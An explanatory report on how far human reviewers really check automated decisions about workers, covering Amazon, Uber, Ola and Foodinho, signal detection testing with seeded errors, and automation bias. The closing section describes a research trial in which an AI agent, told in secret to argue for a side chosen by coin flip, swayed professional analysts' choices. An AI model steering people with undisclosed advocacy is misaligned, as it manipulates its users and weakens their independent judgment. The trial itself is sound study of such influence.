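The best-known example is Amazon's system for tracking each warehouse worker's productivity. A lawyer for the company described it in a 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, a US federal labour agency, in response to a dismissed worker's complaint. The news site The Verge later obtained the letter. According to a passage reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor, terminate employees*, the system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over quality or productivity "without input from supervisors". About 300 workers at one Baltimore warehouse lost their jobs over productivity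 in 13 months.

The system also recorded "time off task", meaning gaps in a worker's activity. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that managers went out daily to ask about these gaps. A manager who accepted the explanation, such as a trip to the bathroom, could stop the warning. According to the letter, the system automatically dismissed workers after several warnings.

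Amazon first replied that supervisors could override the process. It then told KUOW that it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed anyone. The company said its own lawyer's description was wrong and that it was trying to correct the record with the labour board. It did not dispute the scale of the dismissals. Business Insider reports that Amazon confirmed the Baltimore dismissals and said the dismissal rate at its warehouses had fallen.

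Both descriptions came from parties with an interest in how the dismissals looked. A lawyer defending a dismissal has a reason to present it as mechanical, because a decision triggered by a timer is hard to blame on a grudge against a particular worker. A company facing headlines about robots that fire people would rather emphasize human involvement. The first reply is also compatible with the letter, since a supervisor may be able to stop a warning that the system would otherwise send automatically.

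The reports do not say how often supervisors stopped a warning, which would help settle the matter more than either description does, or whether anyone looked at a worker's whole file before the dismissal. If the letter was accurate, dismissal followed from the number of warnings, so a manager could check every absence carefully without anyone deciding whether the person should lose their job.

An override also leaves the target in place. Amazon said it retrained workers who fell behind and changed the required rates only when more than 75 percent of a facility's workers were meeting them. A supervisor who thought the rate was too high for one job could at best cancel the warnings one at a time.

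### Two reviewers and no evidence of what they did

Uber's process for drivers it suspected of fraud included a human decision before the final step, a safeguard that Amazon's lawyer did not describe. The company told the Dutch courts that its software, ERAF, used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud, and that two members of its operational risk team then had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary of the case, adds that internal protocols required these employees to analyse facts beyond the software's output.

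In 2021 a court in Amsterdam held that deactivation involved human intervention because two employees made the final decision, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* case note.

Because both reviewers must agree to a deactivation, either can block it. This rule protects drivers less when the reviewers are not independent, and two people who read the same software report under the same protocol are not. If each reviewer independently caught half of the false accusations, only a quarter would get past both. If the second reviewer always agreed with the first, half would get through, and if both followed the software, all of them would.

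Uber told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that its risk team in Kraków had investigated the cases of three deactivated drivers by hand. The court asked for evidence of what the team had done. In April 2023 it found that Uber had not shown the investigations to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023* case note. The court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to, after a first warning and a temporary block, before deciding on their accounts. It therefore treated the three deactivations as solely automated.

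A fourth driver lost on this point because Uber said it had interviewed the driver before the deactivation. Nobody disputed this, and the court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible enough.

The difference between the four cases suggests that interviewing the driver is a useful but imperfect sign of meaningful review. A driver can explain that a suspicious detour was due to a closed road, which the software may have no way of knowing. But an interviewer may have already made a decision, and a reviewer who never calls the driver may still study the trip records closely. The ruling establishes that Uber could not show what its reviewers contributed in three cases, but not that the reviewers approved everything or that the drivers were innocent.

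The court's other rulings that day covered decisions in which a human reviewer's role was less obvious. Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that the court treated several processes at Uber and its competitor Ola as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and computing "fraud probability scores". Ola had already lost a case in 2021 that partly concerned penalties on drivers' pay. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said the case was the first he knew of in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions as defined in the GDPR.

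A person can stop and examine a deactivation because it is a single event. But if a driver gets slightly worse rides every day because of a score, nothing may ever prompt a review, even if the driver eventually loses as much income as they would from a deactivation.

### Suspension first, review later

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over incidents between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. The French regulator, CNIL, had received the original complaint from more than 170 drivers. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

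Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision. The company disputes some of the facts and the size of the fine. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling reports that Uber says suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also says that few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers deactivations for one reason in one year and does not show how many drivers Uber suspended temporarily.

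The two sides agree more than this suggests about the temporary suspensions. Uber mainly argues that the suspensions were short and that people reviewed the permanent decisions. A later review can restore a driver's account, but by then the driver has already lost income. For someone who lives from week to week, a mistaken ten-day suspension may do more damage than a low score that a manager reads and ignores. The European Data Protection Board says that Uber has stopped the violations. On 2 September 2026, drivers from several countries launched a class action against the company in Amsterdam, according to Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of "gig workers"*.

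Foodinho, an Italian food courier company owned by the delivery platform Glovo, also suspended people before hearing from them. In October 2022, a courier named Sebastian Galassi died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence, and his account received a deactivation message. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, then inspected the company. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) describes the process as the company explained it.

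When Foodinho suspected fraud or another breach, it suspended the courier's account and sent them an email. The courier had six days to reply. The operations team read any reply and either restored the account or sent what staff called a termination letter. Couriers who did not reply also received the letter.

The company insisted that an employee always carried out the deactivation by hand. That may be true, but the employee had a defence to consider only if the courier wrote in time. The manual step may therefore have meant very little for a courier who spent the week in hospital or missed the email.

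Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy in 2022, about 17 a day. It also recorded 53,861 blocked accounts. Blocking is a separate measure for problems such as an expired document or too much undeposited cash. Only 36,545 couriers completed an order that year, so the number of blocked accounts probably includes repeated blocks or people who never made a delivery. Block notices went out automatically, and an employee checked the courier's documents only afterwards.

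Many of these blocks were presumably correct, and checking whether a licence has expired requires no deliberation. But a wrong date in the system would stop a courier from working just as quickly, and the courier would have to wait for someone to notice the error.

### Wrong decisions, repeated errors and useless appeals

The most obvious harm from nominal review is that a person loses a job or an interview they should have had. The cases provide little evidence of how often this happens. The British drivers' union ADCU reported more than 1,000 cases since 2018 of drivers who said Uber had wrongly accused them of fraud, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*. Uber said that manual reviews came first. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this figure without knowing how many of those drivers were innocent and how many drivers Uber deactivated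 in total.

A faulty rule can also affect more people than a biased or careless manager can, because it covers everyone the company applies it to rather than one manager's staff. Amazon's lawyer wrote that the company monitored productivity in this way at all its North American fulfilment centres.

Foodinho's "excellence score" shows how a design choice can affect a whole workforce. The company rated couriers on deliveries completed, missed shifts, customer feedback and work at busy times, then rescaled the results within each city. In its own example, if a city's couriers ranged from 4 to 5 out of 5, the system stretched that range to run from 0 to 5, so a courier with 4 would get 0. A reviewer who saw only the final scores would reasonably take good couriers near the bottom of a strong group for terrible ones. Checking individual cases would not reveal the problem unless the reviewer knew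 how the rescaling worked.

An appeal could correct some of these errors, but only if workers know that they can appeal and what to argue. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* reports that Foodinho's standard messages did not tell couriers that they could contest a block or deactivation. Couriers could see how many customers had given them a thumbs down, but not which customers or for which orders. They could send the support team a general complaint, but the team could probably do little with it because the courier could not say which delivery the customer had misjudged. The Garante fined the company €5 million for violations that affected over 35,000 couriers. This was its second fine against the company, after one in 2021.

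Uber told the four drivers in the Amsterdam case that its decision was final, and gave three of them no details of what they had done. On appeal, the court ordered Uber and Ola to explain the factors in their automated decisions and how much weight each carried. It rejected the companies' argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports that Uber was penalised €584,000 in October 2023 for not complying.

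The driver whom Uber had interviewed got no such explanation. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions, because an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person decides. Under this limit, a worker who appeals and speaks briefly with a reviewer who then follows the software could end up less informed than a worker who had no reviewer at all.

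The last harm falls on the employee who operates the system. After Galassi's death, an employee disabled his account so that nobody else could use it. The system required a reason but did not list death as an option, so the reason was recorded as "other". The system then sent the deactivation message, as it did whenever a courier's status changed. In December 2022 Foodinho said that the system had sent the message automatically, by mistake. In March 2023 it attributed the message to "human error".

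On the facts the Garante records, the employee had a sensible reason for acting and chose from the options on the screen, and the company later attributed the error to a human. The employee may have been able to prevent the message in some way the company did not describe. Of the cases, this is the only one with anything on record close to Elish's moral crumple zone, perhaps because companies seldom blame individual reviewers in public, or because outsiders seldom hear about it when they do.

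### Are managers more reliable?

Employers have a serious argument that managers are not very good at these decisions either. Managers tire and have favourites, and two of them may treat the same absence differently. National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools* reports that the ICO accepts that automation can help employers handle large numbers of applications more efficiently and consistently. The lawyer's letter about Baltimore referred to standardised performance measures, which a supervisor with a grudge would find harder to distort.

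Software usually applies a given rule more consistently than a group of managers would, but the rule itself can be wrong, as it would be if a hiring tool marked down everyone who answered briefly. Scoring can also differ between places. Foodinho rescaled its scores by city and weighted the components differently in each. In Florence, for example, the number of deliveries counted for 45 percent and customer ratings for 33 percent. Two couriers with identical records could therefore receive different scores in different cities, though the company may have had good reasons for this.

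One-sided review also loses some of the consistency the employer paid for. The software scores all 200 applicants the same way, but the manager reviews only the top 50. If the manager's judgment is better than the software's, the other 150 applicants don't benefit from it, and if it is worse, the review makes the shortlist worse.

These cases cannot show whether managers or software make fewer mistakes. The courts and regulators examined how the companies reached their decisions and what they told people, not whether the decisions were correct. The cases are also not a random sample, because most began with a complaint, and workers who were content with an automated decision had no reason to complain. A fair test would have managers and software decide the same cases, separately and together, and count their errors against known correct answers.

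The defence supports automation, so it does not help an employer that claims its managers decide. If an employer believes that its software rejects applicants more fairly than its managers would, the ICO allows it to automate the rejections openly, with the legal safeguards for automated decisions. At least some of the ten suitable applicants among the reds would then know to ask for a person to review their rejection. If a manager clicked through the 150 rejections instead, those applicants would have no reason to doubt that a person had already considered them.

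## Testing whether reviewers can detect wrong outputs

An employer can test directly whether its managers notice its software's mistakes by having them review outputs already known to be right or wrong and counting the errors they catch. Even managers with enough time, complete files and the authority to overrule the software may miss mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts such tests with checklists, which an auditor uses to confirm that the reviewer had training and that a stop button exists. Checklists are cheap, but the auditor may end up assuming that the oversight works. Testing detection takes money and expertise, and it is unclear how often an employer should repeat the test as the software and staff change.

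A reviewer can catch every mistake by objecting to everything, so counting the mistakes caught is not enough. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) therefore proposes treating error detection as a signal detection task. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they report one of them.

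### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose warehouse software drafts 1,000 warnings about idle time. Of these, 950 are right and 50 are wrong, perhaps because a scanner failed. A manager reads each warning and either cancels it or lets it go out, which gives four possible results:

| | Manager cancels the warning | Manager lets it go out |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning is wrong** | Hit | Miss |
| **Warning is right** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

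(Psychologists usually call the last result a "correct rejection", because the observer rejects the idea that a signal is present.)

Two proportions describe the whole table. H is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer catches, and F is the share of correct outputs the reviewer overturns.

The theory assumes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, since some wrong warnings look fine and some right ones look odd. The reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a certain level. If suspicion in each group follows a bell curve of the same width, H and F are enough to calculate two measures:

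- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the two curves. At a d′ of 0, the reviewer objects to right and wrong outputs equally often. A reviewer who catches 84 percent of wrong outputs and overturns 16 percent of right ones has a d′ of about 2. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which the reviewer objects, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A higher value means that the reviewer needs more evidence before objecting.

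Two managers who review the same 1,000 warnings might produce these results:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong warnings cancelled | 10 of 50 (H = 0.20) | 30 of 50 (H = 0.60) |
| Right warnings cancelled | 10 of 950 (F = 0.0105) | 95 of 950 (F = 0.10) |
| z(H) and z(F) | −0.84 and −2.31 | 0.25 and −1.28 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.47 | 1.53 |
| Criterion, c | 1.57 | 0.51 |
| Mistakes left after review | 40 + 10 = 50 | 20 + 95 = 115 |

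B catches three times as many errors as A, mostly because B objects on weaker evidence. B is hardly any better at telling a wrong warning from a right one. A's review leaves 50 mistakes, the same number as no review would, and B's leaves 115.

The number of overrides doesn't show how well a reviewer detects wrong outputs. Someone who cancelled 125 warnings at random would catch about 6 of the wrong ones and have a d′ of about 0. An employer that looked only at the number of overrides might well conclude that B, with 125, was more careful than A, with 20.

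Percent correct is also a poor measure. Reviewer A decides correctly in 95 percent of cases, but so does a manager who approves everything without reading it. Wixted (2026) warns in *Signal Detection Theory* that this kind of score mixes sensitivity with readiness to object, even though it looks free of theoretical assumptions.

### What a missed error costs

The comparison so far treats a missed error (a wrong warning that goes out) and a false alarm (a right warning that the manager cancels) as equally bad. That is hard to defend if a worker loses their job after several warnings. The next table counts each false alarm as one unit of harm and gives the total harm for three different weights on a missed error.

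| Cost of one missed error | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 115 |
| 4 | 200 | 170 | 175 |
| 10 | 500 | 410 | 295 |

B becomes the better reviewer once a missed error is more than 4.25 times as harmful as a false alarm. If that ratio is below about 3.2, the employer would do better with no review than with B.

For a given sensitivity d′, the best criterion c is ln(r/k) ÷ d′, where there are r right outputs for every wrong one and a missed error is k times as bad as a false alarm. Here r is 19. A's criterion is about right if a missed error is twice as bad as a false alarm, and B's is about right if it is nearly nine times as bad. The two managers may just disagree about how bad an unfair warning is, perhaps without having discussed it.

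By the same formula, if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a reviewer with a modest d′ of 1.5 and the best possible criterion would reduce the 50 mistakes only to about 48. With a d′ of 3, the reviewer could reduce them to about 21. Telling the first reviewer to be stricter or more lenient would barely help. That reviewer needs better evidence, such as the scanner's maintenance log shown next to the warning.

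An employer should decide how much weight to give missed errors relative to false alarms before the test, since afterwards it could choose whichever weighting makes its reviewers look good. This decision is awkward because missed errors mostly harm the worker, while false alarms mostly harm the employer.

### Equal accuracy can hide different criteria

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found in an experiment with 290 people that AI advice can change people's criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before saying yes, without visibly changing their accuracy. Participants saw sets of 16 words, some of them misleading, and judged whether a theme was present. A control group worked alone. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and two of these also got extra explanations or tools. A fifth group could explore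 the evidence but got no recommendation.

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but all three groups that saw recommendations had a lower criterion than the control group, so they needed less evidence to say the theme was present. The group that explored the evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the control group. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but knowledge had no effect on their criterion.

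The criterion here applies to the judgment of whether the theme is present, not to the decision to object to the AI. In a workplace, the equivalent might be how much evidence a reviewer needs before agreeing that a driver committed fraud. If recommendations lowered that threshold, the company would catch more fraud but also accuse more innocent drivers. Its overall accuracy might stay the same, and a report that gave only accuracy would hide the change from the drivers it harmed. The participants were members of the public who each solved 20 puzzles, so the size of the effect among professionals with real cases is uncertain.

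### Why rare errors are harder to catch

When a system improves, its errors become rarer, and people tend to miss a larger share of rare errors. Most of the evidence comes from visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of bags. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

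Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute this pattern mainly to the criterion. People who rarely find a target start demanding more evidence before reporting one, while their sensitivity changes much less. Radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, so professional experience does not prevent it.

Feedback can make the effect stronger. If reviewers learn after every case whether they were right, and nearly every case is fine, the feedback mostly confirms that approving was correct. Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which people missed more of the rare mismatches only when they received feedback. Recruiters seldom learn what happened to the people they rejected, so the effect may be weaker for them than for laboratory subjects. Checking an application also differs from scanning a picture,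 and the size of the effect in hiring or discipline is not yet known.

As errors become rarer, a smaller share of a reviewer's objections is justified, even if the reviewer's accuracy stays the same. Suppose B catches 60 percent of wrong outputs and overturns 10 percent of right ones. If 500 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 86 percent of B's objections are justified. That share falls to 24 percent with 50 wrong outputs and to 3 percent with 5. A reviewer whose objections nearly always turn out to be mistaken will probably stop objecting, and their boss may encourage this.

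Rare errors are also hard to study. If 1 percent of outputs are wrong, an employer would have to check about 10,000 outputs thoroughly to find 100 errors before it could work out what share its reviewers had caught.

### Planting errors on purpose

A seeded error is a known wrong output that the employer places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. The practice is well established in airport baggage screening. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes systems that project pre-recorded images of bombs, guns or knives onto X-ray images of real passengers' bags. Regulators in many countries require such systems, and airports also use the results to identify officers who miss too many of the projected images.

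To adapt this for warehouse warnings, an employer could take a closed case in which the worker really was idle and change one fact. For example, the maintenance log might now show that the scanner was offline for those 50 minutes. The warning is then wrong, and a reviewer who normally sees the log can discover the error. If the log isn't on the reviewer's screen, the employer should still record a miss, but separately, because it reflects missing information rather than a lack of skill.

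Seeded errors should resemble the mistakes that the system really makes, which the employer can partly learn from complaints and successful appeals. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), participants searched for two different letters, and seeding improved detection of each letter roughly in proportion to how often the researchers had seeded it. A manager who gets used to seeded scanner faults may therefore get better at noticing those faults but not at noticing that the software has confused two workers with the same name.

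The test should also include errors in both directions. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Every teacher saw a piece of student work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other, so the suggested grade was either three points too low or three points too high. Teachers corrected the harsh grade less when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label made no significant difference for the generous grade, so a test with only generous errors would have missed the label's effect.

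Some seeded errors also have to go where reviewers seldom look. If an employer seeds errors only among applicants whom the software marked green, managers who barely glance at those marked red, as in the ICO's case study, could get a perfect score. Other errors have to appear at the end of a shift or in the middle of a busy week. Random timing keeps reviewers from learning when to expect them.

Seeded errors let the employer calculate only H. To calculate F, the employer also needs to know how often reviewers overturn right outputs, and Wixted notes that researchers surprisingly often test only one of the two. Objections are usually few enough for someone to re-examine all of them, which for B means 125 cases instead of 1,000. The person who re-examines them should not know what the software or the reviewer decided.

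The employer must keep the seeded cases secret, because a case that circulates among reviewers no longer tests detection. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, withhold the questions from their own test of AI-assisted work for this reason. They also recommend working out beforehand how well someone could score using the strategy that takes the least effort. If reviewers can paste a case into a chatbot and ask whether anything is wrong, the employer should try this first. Otherwise it may mistake the chatbot's sensitivity for the reviewer's.

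### How many seeded errors are enough

Small tests give very imprecise results. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 seeded errors, the measured hit rate is 70 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 48 to 85 percent. If the same reviewer overturns 10 percent of correct outputs, that interval corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2 to 2.3. If the reviewer catches 70 of 100 errors instead, the interval for the hit rate narrows to about 60 to 78 percent.

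Chance could easily explain why one manager catches 14 of 20 seeded errors and another catches 17. Testing each manager on 100 seeded errors would make the comparison more reliable, but it would take 100 working days if each manager reviews 100 warnings a day and one in 100 is seeded. An employer that mainly wants to know whether its process works can get an answer sooner by combining managers' results. Ten managers with 20 seeded errors each provide 200 observations, though these provide somewhat less information than 200 independent observations would, because some managers are consistently better than others.

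The formulas also fail for a manager who approves everything, which is the case that matters most for nominal review. H and F are both 0, and z(0) is undefined. Wixted recommends a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of cases. For the 1,000 warnings, this gives an H of 0.01 and an F of about 0.0005, so the manager who read nothing gets a d′ of about 0.95. This apparent skill comes entirely from having 19 times as many right outputs as wrong ones. Employers should therefore always report the raw counts, which need no further analysis when a reviewer catches 0 of 50 wrong outputs.

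The assumption of two bell curves with the same width may also be wrong. Wixted suggests a more robust alternative, the area under a curve that plots H against F as the criterion changes. To use it, an employer would ask reviewers to rate their suspicion of each output, say from 1 to 6. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half.

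### Practical and ethical limits

A seeded error must never take effect. If a manager approves a seeded warning, the employer has to stop it before it reaches a worker, and a seeded applicant must not take an interview slot from a real one. Every seeded case also uses time the reviewer could have spent on a real case.

Seeding changes the behaviour it measures. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a rare letter T among Ls. They found more of the real targets when the researchers scattered 50 extra targets, with feedback, among 250 ordinary trials. False alarms did not rise noticeably. A later experiment suggested that the extra targets helped because they made targets seem more common, not because of the feedback. Better detection helps whoever depends on the review, but the measured hit rate may be higher than the rate without seeding. An employer that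 wants to rely on the measured rate should probably keep seeding at about the same frequency.

Inserting known targets does not always improve screening. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier research in which bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known targets did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen the images.

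Seeding also involves deceiving employees. An employer can reduce the deception by telling reviewers that some cases contain seeded errors, but not which ones. It should be very careful about disciplining anyone over the results. A reviewer who loses their job for catching only 10 of 20 seeded errors would have much the same complaint as the warehouse workers who were dismissed based on a count of warnings.

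Simulations avoid some of these problems because no real decisions depend on them. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians, over a third of them final-year medical students, to classify recorded heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers made the AI's accuracy fall from 90 percent in the first ten recordings to zero in the last ten. An ethics board had approved the study, and the researchers explained the deception to participants afterwards.

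Once the AI began to deteriorate, the participants classified the sounds more accurately than it did, so they must have rejected some of its wrong answers. Yet only 6 of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable. Reviewers can evidently catch individual errors without noticing that the whole system is failing. An employer that wants to test whether reviewers notice such a decline needs to give them a series of outputs that get worse, because planting isolated errors doesn't test this.

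### When people disagree about which outputs are wrong

All of these calculations require ground truth, an independent standard of which outputs were right or wrong. Researchers can use a maintenance log to check whether a scanner was working, but it is much harder to establish whether the software ranked applicants fairly. Langer, Baum and Schlicker acknowledge that anyone who applies signal detection to unfairness must first choose a standard of fairness.

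*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives an example in which whether an output counts as wrong depends on the choice of fairness standard. Ten women and ten men apply for a job, and the software selects three women and four men for interviews. The developer's standard is that every group's selection rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 30 percent and the men's is 40 percent, a ratio of 75 percent, so the list is unfair by that standard. But the employer may judge the same list fair. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the reviewer is not bound by the developer's number and should consider EU discrimination law, which has relied less on statistics and more on context.

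A reviewer's objection to this list counts as a hit under the developer's standard but may count as a false alarm under the employer's. The numbers are also so small that inviting one more woman would have made the two rates equal.

Disagreements of this kind can change a reviewer's measured sensitivity considerably. Suppose a second panel examines B's 95 false alarms and decides that 20 of those outputs were wrong. B would then have caught 50 of 70 errors and overturned 75 of 930 right outputs, so B's d′ would rise from 1.53 to 1.97 even though B's decisions stayed the same.

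Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the standard themselves. In the experiments in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants a rule for deciding from three performance scores who deserved a pay rise. Participants then reviewed decisions by a fictional panel of supervisors and flagged those they suspected were biased. Because the rule defined which decisions were fair, the researchers could calculate d′ and c. They found that whether the panel had denied or granted a rise had a small effect on sensitivity and a large effect on the criterion. Participants were more ready to suspect bias when the panel had denied a rise than when it had granted one.

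If reviewers at work behave the same way, they will question an unfair rejection more readily than an unfair advantage, though an unfair advantage may also deprive another applicant of the job. But the result depends on a rule that everyone had learned and accepted. Jakob and colleagues point out that reviewers outside the laboratory often lack both such a standard and the comparison cases that would reveal unequal treatment. For example, a recruiter who reads one woman's application cannot see what score the software would have given a man with the same record.

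An employer could create that comparison by submitting the same application twice with only the name changed. If the scores differ, at least one of them is wrong, even if nobody can agree on how suitable the applicant is. This tests the software but not the reviewer's skill, because a reviewer who sees only one of the two applications has no way to detect the error.

Seeded errors work best for testing individual reviewers when facts can show that an output is wrong, as with a bad transcription, a wrong date or a qualification that the software overlooked. Unequal treatment of groups should be checked through the longer-term monitoring that Gaube and colleagues describe, and whoever does it needs a standard of fairness that the employer has chosen and can defend. A high d′ on seeded transcription errors does not show that the same reviewers would notice discrimination.

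## How a recommendation changes the reviewer's decision

Tests with seeded errors measure how often reviewers object to a wrong output, but they don't explain why a competent reviewer accepts one. One reason is that reviewers usually see the system's answer before judging the case themselves. That answer affects what they look for, how long they look and what they would have to explain if they disagreed.

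Automation bias can therefore arise in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

### Four routes from advice to agreement

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number seen first, in 1974. In their best-known experiment, a rigged wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65, and participants then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw 10 and 45 percent among those who saw 65, although the number was irrelevant to the question. A score from hiring software is more relevant, so reviewers have more reason to stay close to it. Suppose a manager would have given an applicant 70 out of 100 unaided, but sees the software's score of 41 first and settles on 58. If the cutoff is 60, the applicant is rejected, and the manager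 probably remembers the rating as generous because it was well above the software's.

A recommendation can also influence what evidence the reviewer looks for. If software flags a driver as probably having committed fraud, the manager will look through the trip records for odd detours, and most drivers have some. The road closure that explains the detour is recorded in a different database, which the manager would open only if they were trying to prove the software wrong.

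Saving effort on checks is often rational. If 5 of 100 warnings are wrong and each warning takes four minutes to check properly, a manager who checks them all spends at least 80 minutes for every error found. If the software improves and only one warning is wrong, that time rises to 400 minutes. A manager with other work to do will start checking less, and few employers would want to pay for the full check.

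Finally, a reviewer can follow a recommendation for fear of having to justify overriding it. Suppose a recruiter thinks there is a 60 percent chance that an applicant the software ranked low is better than the one it ranked first. Choosing the lower-ranked applicant is the better bet, but it leaves a 40 percent chance of a mistake for which only the recruiter would be blamed. If the top-ranked applicant is hired and turns out badly, the recruiter can point to the ranking. The recruiter may therefore approve the top-ranked applicant even after correctly judging that the other is probably better.

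Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's output protects against anchoring and probably against one-sided searching. It helps much less against fear, because a frightened reviewer can still change their answer after seeing the output. It also makes the effort problem worse, because it gives reviewers more work.

### A trial in which a coin chose the advice

The effect of advice is hard to study at work because a good reviewer will agree with good advice for legitimate reasons. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that the AI company Anthropic published in October 2026, avoids this problem. Fifty professional analysts worked with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions of its own, and the researchers decided by coin flip what the agent would recommend.

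The analysts had to recommend whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end its advisory service for farms. About 40 percent of members had enrolled. The service had to raise productivity by roughly 3 to 4 percent to be worthwhile, but the cooperative's board had not defined productivity. Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and then submitted an estimate and a recommendation.

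On the way they had to make five decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with both options for each:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms (difference-in-differences) | Levels of productivity, with statistical adjustment |
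| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms | The full membership |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll the service out | Discontinue it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row, but the two can produce different estimates. If the service helps only small farms, it looks better when every farm counts equally than when large farms count for more. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold.

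For each decision by each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify data, and to concede if the data clearly favoured the other option. The analysts did not know the agent had been assigned a side.

They went with the agent's side in 86 percent of the four analytical decisions. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four effects to estimate:

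| Effect of the agent's leaning | Size in percentage points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| On the four analytical decisions | +72 | below 0.001 |
| On the final recommendation | +17 | 0.069 |
| On recommending a policy that conflicts with the analyst's own estimate | +23 | 0.110 |
| On abandoning a side the analyst had already taken | +53 | below 0.001 |

The last row covers analysts who had already committed to a side and so had the best chance of resisting the agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, reports that they switched sides 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed with them. The 53-point difference implies that they switched only about 7 percent of the time when it agreed.

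The two middle rows are inconclusive. With 50 people, a real effect of 17 points on the recommendation could easily miss statistical significance. The agent could also influence the recommendation through the four earlier decisions. In an exploratory analysis, the sides assigned on those decisions alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common answer. An analyst could therefore reject the agent's advice on what to tell the board and still give a recommendation that resulted from the earlier coin flips.

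### Why randomising the advice measures deference

Measures such as d′ and c require a known correct answer. There is none here, because yield per hectare is no more correct than yield per unit of cost. Random assignment lets researchers measure deference (how far a person's decision depends on the advice) without knowing which answer is right.

Suppose 90 of 100 analysts would choose yield per hectare if left alone, and the agent has no influence on them. The coin assigns the agent to argue for yield per hectare with half of them and for yield per cost with the other half. In the first group 45 of 50 analysts match the agent, and in the second 5 of 50 do, so the overall match rate is 50 percent. Without the agent's influence, the rate would be 50 percent whatever the analysts preferred, so anything above that comes from the agent.

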